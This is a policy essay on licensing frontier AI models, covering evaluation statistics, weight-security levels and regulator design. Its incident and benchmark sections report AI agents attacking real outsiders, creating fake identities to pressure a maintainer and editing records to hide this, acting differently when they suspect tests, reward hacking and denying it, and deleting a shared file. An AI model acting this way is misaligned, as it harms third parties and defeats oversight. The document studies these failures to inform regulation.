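A company could run 30,000 short trials quite cheaply, but long, realistic ones are scarce. Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's two cyber ranges in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. That is precise enough for a capability evaluation, because a single success proves that the model can do the task, but far too imprecise to show that a model almost never does something. People would also have to check the results. If an expert took 20 minutes to read each trial's record, 30,000 trials would take 10,000 hours, or more than five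 years of one person's work.

The formula also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, more trials of the same kind will not reveal the problem.

Trials are also not independent if agents can see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94 per cent did if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A model that passed thousands of solo trials could therefore fail when customers used it in teams of agents, so the authority would have to test teams as well.

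### A test that harmed outsiders

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. It had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters to find out the most the models could do.

AISI counted 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21 per cent.

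In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents reused its accounts, so these 122 runs were not fully independent.

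AISI's general security monitoring triggered an alert when it detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI accepts part of the blame because it had no real-time monitoring of the tests and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct.

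A law that required dangerous tests would also need safety rules for the testers. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### The replays

AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had done this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack from the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. An agent on a long task regularly replaces its full history with a summary. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access supplied the results of its actions. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

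After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample they observed, even with 16 edits. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in these replays often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

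This is a serious problem for evaluations that rely on questions. Mythos 5 could have passed a written exam on the ethics of hacking and then failed in practice. It also often justified the attack with bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably engaging in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. A monitor that trusted this reasoning might have let the attack continue.

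### Why the newer models did better

To find out how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of earlier failed attempts and gave the model a chance to attack somebody unconnected with the task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

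| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

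A release standard that counted only attacks would have passed GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, the two models at the bottom of the table, because neither attacked. But neither result is very reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it did not see a practical way to attack, so it might do worse where attacking was easier. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but Anthropic's newer models suspected they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs.

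Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it recreated a separate incident involving Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm less often than Mythos 5 had, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

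Awareness of a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its developer could argue that a model's attack on a target it believed to be imaginary shows little about how it would treat a real one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such failures anyway, and the July incident supports their recommendation, because Mythos 5 had described a real maintainer as simulated. A licensing authority should announce before testing starts that it will count these failures. Otherwise, every licence refusal will lead to a dispute about what the model believed.

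Failed tests are more useful than passed ones to a regulator deciding whether to allow a release. AISI's figures would justify keeping Mythos 5 away from unsupervised work on the open internet, but they would not justify certifying Opus 5.5 as safe.

### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that was asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

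GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest fraud rate of the 20 models, at 0.8 per cent of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0 per cent. The gap between Google's two models is a good reason to test each model even if its developer already holds a licence.

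The benchmark easily separates a model that cheats in half its runs from one that rarely does, but it is much less useful near a pass mark. If the authority set the limit at 5 per cent and gave each model 125 runs, the fewest Gray Swan's design allows, a model that cheated five times would pass with 4 per cent and one that cheated ten times would fail with 8 per cent. But the true rate could be as high as 9 per cent for the first model and as low as 4 per cent for the second. Repeats of the same scenario also tend to produce the same result, so the real uncertainty is greater.

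Most of the cheating in these tests would do little harm, and a low rate of cheating does not rule out a rare disaster, so Gray Swan's results are better suited to deciding how much supervision an agent needs than whether anyone may use it. Two features of the tests would still be worth copying. The firm that runs the tests did not build most of the models, and it keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them.

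Cheating by models can also make capability evaluations unreliable. AISI found in July 2026 that all five models it examined had cheated on cyber tasks. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked.

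Cheating can raise a model's scores substantially. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on a public hacking benchmark. They passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Some had looked up published solutions. Telling the models not to cheat, and threatening them with automatic failure, reduced cheating but did not stop it. An authority that read only the scores could refuse to approve a model because of hacking skills it did not have. People or reliable software would have to check how the model got its answers, as AISI does before it publishes results.

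### Testing by agreement

The main American government body for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on the risks and ways to reduce them. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

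The agreements are voluntary. CAISI can tell a company what it found, advise other agencies and help them decide what to buy, but the company decides whether to fix a problem or delay a release. CAISI can test models whose weights are public, such as DeepSeek's, without an agreement. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were much more likely than agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they processed.

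An executive order of June 2026 provided only for voluntary review before release, according to Khan. The government can still pressure a company by other means, as it did with Anthropic that month. ARI reports that the government also asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6, and calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

### A compulsory test that cannot block release

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI proposed a stronger role for CAISI in a blueprint for a federal law. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI would test their capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without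 penalty.

Khan concludes that CAISI would in practice be a well-funded red team whose findings the developer had to disclose, but would not really be able to block a release. This would improve on voluntary testing, because a company would be embarrassed to publish a warning and then ignore it. Khan thinks disclosure and liability together are workable for most risks, but not for catastrophes, because neither can undo them.

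The deadline weakens the test most when CAISI is busiest. Gray Swan's reports on five new models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI were all dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. Suppose CAISI received all five at once and had three teams, each evaluation took three weeks, and the deadline was 30 days. The teams would finish three models in time. The other two would take until about the sixth week, so their developers could release them with the tests half done. A developer worried about its results would have a reason to submit its model in a busy month.

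Khan suggests giving CAISI enough money to keep up, or a limited extension when it misses a deadline. In the example, two weeks would be enough. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, implies funding of about $100 million a year. Khan expects the main shortages to be in expert staff and secure computers for classified work. Because there are only about five frontier developers, Khan also suggests that Congress consider using government assessors for the periodic audits that OpenAI would leave to private firms.

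Under OpenAI's design, no single official could stop a company from publishing a model, which Khan acknowledges is an advantage. Someone who distrusts the government more than the developers might reasonably prefer this design. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. That would be approval regulation, and it would require a definition of failure, which OpenAI's plan does not need.

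### Pass or fail, or release by stages

A pass mark is clear, and officials would find it harder to relax for a favoured company. But it makes release depend heavily on small differences in uncertain scores. It also treats a model that needs closer supervision the same as one that nobody should use.

The alternative is to let access widen as the evidence improves. Companies already do something like this. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes Mythos 5 as restricted, while Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public with cyber safeguards on. A licence could turn the practice into stages with conditions:

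| Stage | Who can use the model | Evidence needed | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff, on monitored systems | Tests of containment and monitoring | Yes |
| Trusted customers | Vetted organisations | Capability evaluation, first safeguard tests | Mostly |
| Public access | Anyone with an account | Safeguards that hold against skilled attackers, record from the previous stage | Mostly, by switching the model off |
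| Published weights | Anyone with a copy | Capability evaluation with the safeguards removed | No |

Trusted customers would also help with the shortage of realistic trials. If 500 organisations each gave the model 60 tasks, the company would have 30,000 trials from real use. But at a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about three of those tasks would go badly wrong for a customer or a bystander. The method therefore suits only failures that people would notice and could recover from. It would also reveal little about misuse, because vetted customers such as hospitals will not ask for help making a nerve agent.

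Staged release also has a political weakness. A company with a thousand paying customers will press hard to move to the next stage, and officials may find it easier to add a mild condition than to refuse. The law could guard against this by stating which results would send a model back a stage. ARI similarly wants a defined procedure for prohibiting, restricting or pausing deployment in the most serious cases.

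A yes-or-no decision is better for publishing weights, because the company cannot recall them if the evidence turns out to be wrong. It is also better for a model that gives serious help with biological weapons and whose safeguards fail against skilled testers. The company could limit most other models to a small group of users until it had shown that it could catch the models' failures.

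## Standards for security

A release licence can limit a model to a few hundred vetted customers, but someone who steals the weights can ignore that limit and remove the safeguards. Theft is a risk even before training ends, because a checkpoint saved along the way can already be a working model. Smith therefore suggested security conditions for every stage, such as a rule that companies may train frontier models only in secure facilities on secure hardware.

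### What a laboratory has to protect

The first priority is to secure a model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on them because they are the product of a company's spending on chips, data and research, and because most staff can use a model without direct access to its weights.

Training methods are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge of them is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and how an employee can pass some of it on in a brief conversation. A rival still needs chips and data to use a stolen method, which delays the harm, but the company cannot cancel the method as it would a stolen password.

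Test results also need protection, because a report on a model's safeguards may describe the attacks that got past them. The company also has to prevent tampering at the computing site. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality, which means keeping secrets in, from integrity, which means that nobody has altered a model without permission. For example, an insider could give a model a secret loyalty to a person or government without stealing anything.

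Criminals, insiders and foreign intelligence services might all try to steal a model's weights. Criminals mostly want money. Insiders already have access, and may act from greed, resentment or fear. Foreign intelligence services can spend years on one target and can bribe or threaten insiders. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of getting at the weights, including stolen passwords, bribery and compromised suppliers. A laboratory that defends well against most of these can still lose the weights through one it has neglected, for example if someone leaves a forgotten copy on an ordinary server.

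### RAND's five levels

RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the kind of attacker each should probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
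| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, insiders | Fewer people with access, software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

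If an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting through any one layer of security, and the layers fail independently, the chance of getting through two is 9 per cent, through four 0.8 per cent, and through eight less than 0.01 per cent. In practice, the layers may not fail independently, because one administrator who controls several of them can let an attacker through all of those.

The limit on outgoing data slows theft because the weights are so large. If hardware capped the connection at 1 megabit per second, stealing the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example would take about 185 days instead of 27 minutes, and the security team would have that long to notice.

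RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. They also argued over whether limits on outgoing data would work. RAND described its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a regulator would have to turn them into one.

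### What level companies have reached

Outsiders can only estimate AI companies' security levels. A leader of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with the companies, said in the May 2025 talk *Security* that no company's level was public. The speaker added that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their laptops, which would fail even SL2.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, places the frontier companies at roughly SL3, with a few measures from SL4. Anthropic, for example, limits outgoing data through its network, whereas SL4 requires limits in hardware. Even the SL3 rating may be too high. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company announced its limited release. Using a model without permission is much less serious than stealing its weights, but SL3 is supposed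 to protect against people with inside access.

Anthropic claims a security level below SL4. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the company's standard as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) adds that the company cannot promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's levels. But the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, found that the framework did not specify the measures for each level, because the company expected them to change. An inspector could hardly check a promise that doesn't specify the measures. Nevo, who also worked on the RAND study, adds in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the company planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo blames weak incentives and competition, which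 also undermine companies' other safety promises.

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, but Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If Anthropic is right, the models most worth stealing could exist a year or more before companies can protect them properly, even if the Task Force meets its goal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also predicts that, on the present path, automated AI research will arrive before SL5.

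### What the highest levels would cost

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The industry could probably afford this, since Anthropic alone now spends almost $10 billion a quarter on computing. The government would own the centres, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as contractors run the national laboratories. Nevo would start with small pilot sites that could run models but not train them.

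The loss of research speed may be harder to accept. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the Task Force's first draft of a detailed standard. Researchers would work on a network with no outside connection, in windowless rooms without wireless devices. The weights would sit in a further enclave, where only tested and approved code could run, so nobody could try a quick change there. Each enclave would have to fit inside one facility, and large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

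Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that protecting training methods to a similar standard would restrict remote work, travel and communication. These restrictions could do more harm than the rules on weights, because researchers get many of their ideas by talking to people outside their own project.

Nobody has published a good estimate of the total productivity a laboratory would lose by isolating its systems. Anthropic built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, but it gave no figure in its October update. In May, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future, though it had done little work on the corresponding physical security.

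If isolation slowed research by 20 per cent, a six-month project would take seven and a half months. The delay would help foreign developers even if the rule bound every American company, but a successful theft would also help them.

A regulator could limit the cost of security by requiring the most for the most dangerous models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes starting with models in internal use, including versions without safeguards, and protecting the riskier ones against standard state operations, roughly SL4. Internal models are easier to isolate because they have no outside customers, but they include the ones that do the company's own research, which it will be least willing to slow down.

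### Security conditions in a licence

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The strictest of its four options for AI works much like a licence. A developer registers its model and assesses the risk, the regulator assigns a tier, and the developer submits a security plan for approval and inspection. The process continues with audits, quarterly risk reports and government attempts to break in, and the regulator can suspend a developer's operations.

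They expect this option to provide the most security and impose the greatest burden. The lighter options are security approval only for companies that sell to the federal government, certification by an industry body, and voluntary cooperation. *AI Integrity* also favors voluntary standards, which would guide companies "without imposing rigid mandates". Voluntary adoption is a sensible way to test a new standard, but the companies with the worst security may not adopt it.

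| Licence condition | What an inspector can verify | What only an attempted intrusion can show |
|---|---|---|
| An accredited site | Whether the rooms, locks and network match the approved plan | Whether somebody can get in anyway |
| A register of all copies of the weights, with two people approving each new one | Access lists, logs and hardware limits | Whether somebody can make a copy that the logs miss |
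| Staff screening matched to access | Whether everyone with access has passed the checks | Whether staff let in a convincing impostor |
| Supply-chain checks | Purchase records and tests on a sample of chips | Whether a tampered part gets through |
| Attack exercises by outsiders | Whether they took place and the company fixed what they found | How far a skilled team gets |
| Reports of suspected theft | Whether reports match the company's alarm records | Whether the company notices a theft at all |

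A government official should accredit the site. Thiergart and colleagues' draft gives this job to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager, which is reasonable for a voluntary standard but would let a licensed company approve its own site.

The draft sorts staff into five tiers and rechecks those closest to the weights every 13 months. It relies on a private version of the U.S. security clearance form. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting may not be enough, since a company cannot search intelligence files. A licensing law could have the government do these checks, as it already does for people who work with dangerous pathogens.

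Nevo proposes quarterly attack exercises led by the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA. Their teams would use unknown software flaws, physical entry, deception and employees' logins. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks are much weaker evidence of security. If twelve similar, independent attempts failed over three years, the true chance of success could still be as high as 22 per cent per attempt. Laboratories therefore need inspections as well as attack exercises, because an inspector can find weaknesses the attackers never tried, such as a missing lock.

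The reporting rule should cover suspected theft even if nobody has been hurt, unlike current state laws. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework would give companies 15 days to report a serious security incident, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That is too long for stolen weights, because the government might be able to find the first copy only in the first hours or days after the theft.

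### A model trained securely and then published

A company might train a model at SL4 and then ask to publish the weights. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is public. The earlier security still kept the decision about publishing open until the tests were complete, and it protected the training methods and any other models on the same network.

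The authority should use the same assessment of the finished model to decide both whether the company may publish it and whether the strict security continues. If a model is dangerous enough that the company must guard it from foreign states, the company should not publish it, because that would give those states a copy. The theft of a model that is safe to publish would be mainly a commercial loss.

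The main exception is a model that is too dangerous to publish immediately. One that is good at finding software flaws, for example, might have to wait until software makers have used it to fix their products. Strict security would make the delay worthwhile by protecting the model from theft in the meantime. When the company publishes the model, it should also release a digital fingerprint of the file so that users can check that they have the version the authority tested.

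### A model served from many data centres

A popular model has to run in many places, which increases the risk that its weights will be stolen. If a company runs it in 20 data centres and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 18 per cent. RAND doubted that standard methods could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

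Limits on outgoing data would still help. If 100,000 people at a time each receive 50 tokens a second, or about 200 bytes, each of the 20 sites sends out about 1 megabyte a second. With a hardware limit at that speed, a thief using the whole connection would need 23 days to remove 2 terabytes, and one who could use only 1 per cent of it unnoticed would need more than six years. The protection is weaker for a model that produces video, because its normal traffic is much larger.

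The limit would not stop someone from stealing a drive or other hardware. Newer chips can keep weights encrypted until they reach the processor, so the data centre's staff cannot read them. Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in this protection, and chip makers do not claim that it withstands physical attack. None of these measures would stop a customer from using the model's answers to train another model.

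A licence could therefore allow a company to offer a model widely only from accredited sites, and only if the model's theft would be serious but not catastrophic. The company could offer a more dangerous model to fewer customers from one or two better-protected sites, though service would be slower for people far away.

### A foreign researcher with a needed skill

In June 2026, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Taken literally, the directive would apply to the company's own foreign staff.

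The worry behind such an order is reasonable. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Chinese citizen who worked at Google with copying hundreds of confidential files about its AI systems. A foreign government can also coerce a loyal employee by threatening relatives who live there. But citizenship is a crude test, since citizens can take bribes too. American laboratories also depend heavily on researchers from abroad.

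A foreign engineer might be one of the few people able to make a new chip run efficiently. The engineer could write and test code on a small model, and a colleague with clearance could move the approved code into the enclave. This protects the weights well but training methods less well, because the engineer may need to understand the large model's design and will remember it.

A licence should require a decision about each person and each kind of access, with reasons given and a chance to appeal. It would also have to state clearly what companies may ask, because American law generally bars them from rejecting permanent residents or refugees for not being citizens unless another law, a regulation or a government contract requires citizenship. Nevo thinks better screening may need exceptions to employment law, and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

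### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Anthropic removes some details from its published roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers. This is prudent, but readers cannot tell whether the missing details describe a good defence or would reveal the lack of one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want third parties, who could read unpublished details, to assess companies' security rigorously. Amodei wants to go further, with embedded evaluators who have "employee-like access", as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

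Every inspector is another person a spy could recruit, and the added risk depends on what the inspector can access. Anthropic shares its full roadmap with all full-time employees, so letting ten screened inspectors read it would add very little risk. If only 30 people could copy the weights, giving ten inspectors that access would increase the number by a third. Inspectors rarely need that access, because they can watch staff carry out a test and read the logs.

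The regulator's own files are a bigger worry, because a foreign intelligence service that stole every laboratory's security plans and intrusion reports could see where each was weakest. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. Files on AI researchers' debts and foreign relatives would be just as useful to someone looking for an insider to bribe or threaten.

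The regulator could leave detailed plans at the laboratory, read them there and keep only its findings. It could also keep each company's findings on a separate isolated system and screen its inspectors as strictly as the staff they inspect. Separating the findings would make it harder to compare companies or notice the same flaw at two of them, so a small group of officials would need access to all the findings.

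By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage. These records would be very useful to an inspector investigating an incident, but they could also reveal training methods to a thief. Inspectors should therefore be able to search them on the company's premises, while the company monitors the search, but not take copies away.

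Mitch and colleagues' strictest option includes publishing the names of companies that break the security rules. The threat of bad publicity is useful, but announcing that a laboratory has failed its intrusion test would invite attacks. The regulator could give the company a short deadline to fix the problem and then publish the failure without technical details. If the company missed the deadline, the regulator could make it move the weights to a secure site or take them offline, and only then publish the failure.

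## The regulator and the legal limits on its power

A licensing system needs a regulator to read security plans, judge test results and sometimes refuse a licence. No American agency has general power to do this for frontier models, so Congress would have to create a regulator or expand an existing body's powers. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration controlled the release of three models without a licensing law, first through export rules and then through requests.

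### The candidates

Smith thought no part of the federal government was fully suited to licensing AI. Whichever office did the job would need its own technical staff, enough money and computers to run experiments, and above all the ability to react quickly to surprises. It would also need the legal power to refuse licences, and some independence from the companies and from politicians who might want to favour one of them.

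The Department of Artificial Intelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill would have that power and no older mission to compete with it, but it would start without staff. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, could take over staff from existing regulators, but a department for AI would have far fewer people to inherit. The president could also dismiss its secretary at any time. A commission whose members serve fixed terms is usually harder for a president to control, though in June 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before the member's term ended.

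S. 2938 would make the Department of Energy the regulator. The department has weapons experts, large computers and long experience handling secrets, but it also builds AI systems for science and has a history of resisting outside regulation of its own laboratories. The bill would let the department test models but would not clearly let it reject them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests frontier models, so it has relevant experience. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Alex Mark and Aaron Scher point out in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that NIST's founding statute lets it write standards but not enforce them or punish anyone. (Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.) NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, whose export office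 handles tens of thousands of licence applications a year. The department therefore knows how to run a licensing system, but it also exists largely to promote American business.

The fourth candidate would be mostly private. American brokers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit organisation funded by industry fees and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA examines its members and can expel them. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Participation would be voluntary at first, but later required for deploying models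 in the United States. Three days after the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.

A body like this could pay salaries closer to the industry's, which no government department can do, but its independence is more doubtful. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk angering any one of them, whereas there are only about five frontier developers. If they split the new body's costs equally, one angry member could threaten a fifth of its budget.

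FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber industry ones, but the Council on Foreign Relations article warns that even a board like that can drift from the public's priorities. The article, whose three writers include former AI chiefs at the National Security Agency (NSA) and NIST, proposes that the work of defining "safe" be funded entirely from outside the industry, and that companies fund only shared testing tools. It also notes that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security secret, while an AI body would produce them quickly.

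The FINRA model has a legal weakness too. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private organisation may use on its own. An AI standards body would likewise need a government agency to confirm a refusal, preferably within the 30 days. The SEC knows how to supervise such a body but has no experience testing models.

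| | New department | Department of Energy | Strengthened CAISI | FINRA-style body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Must recruit nearly everyone | Strong on weapons and classified work | Strong on testing models | Can pay more than the government |
| Independence | No rival mission, but the president can dismiss its head | Builds AI itself | Part of a department that promotes business | Depends on fees from a few developers |
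| Speed | Probably a year or more to open | Testing programme within 90 days under S. 2938 | Already testing | Quick to start as a voluntary scheme |
| Power to refuse | Yes, under the bill | Not expressly, under S. 2938 | None at present | Only with a government agency behind it |

The best arrangement would probably leave the testing to CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories and give the licensing decision to a small commission whose members serve fixed terms. The commission would not have to hire hundreds of machine-learning experts, and the testers would have no earlier licensing decision to defend. The drawback is an extra handover in a process that has to finish in weeks.

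### How a capable agency could still fail

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), ask whether the FDA's model of drug approval would work for AI. They define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a licence that depends at least partly on the results. On this definition, the power to refuse a licence keeps bad products off the market and also gives companies a reason to run good experiments. An agency that can only give advice would find it hard to create that incentive.

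Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless found the fit poor in several respects. The product is hard to define. Some of the possible harms are so uncertain that nobody can sensibly estimate their probability, and they may affect people who did not choose to use the system. Many firms also share the work. If a start-up builds an agent on a laboratory's model and runs it in a third company's data centre, it isn't obvious whose licence the regulator should refuse. They thought approval might become more workable as testing improved and officials learned from lighter rules.

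Rules lighter than licensing also have problems. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues (2024) warned against adopting disclosure, registration, licensing or auditing rules before checking that they were technically and institutionally feasible. A register is of little use if the law cannot define which systems belong on it, or if the regulator's staff don't have time to read the entries. Licensing and auditing both need agreed standards, and without a standard for refusing licences, officials may end up rewarding good paperwork. Replacing a licence with an audit therefore does not fix the government's lack of knowledge, although it makes a mistake less harmful to the company.

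Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, goes further in *Regulating AI Development* (2026). He doubts that compulsory safety tests before release would work at all, because the risks are so broad, people use the models in so many ways and the technology changes so fast. This is a serious objection to a regulator that only tests finished models, but it has much less force against one that inspects how a laboratory works.

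### Permission without a licensing law

In late May 2026, President Trump postponed an executive order on AI after the White House had invited company executives to the signing. He signed a version on 2 June. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the two texts as nearly identical, while Koonin calls the signed order a scaled-back version of a more ambitious draft.

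*Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets up a voluntary process. The NSA director uses classified tests of hacking ability to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this can be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A later clause states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but thought it set up significant procedures, including the NSA tests and the review period.

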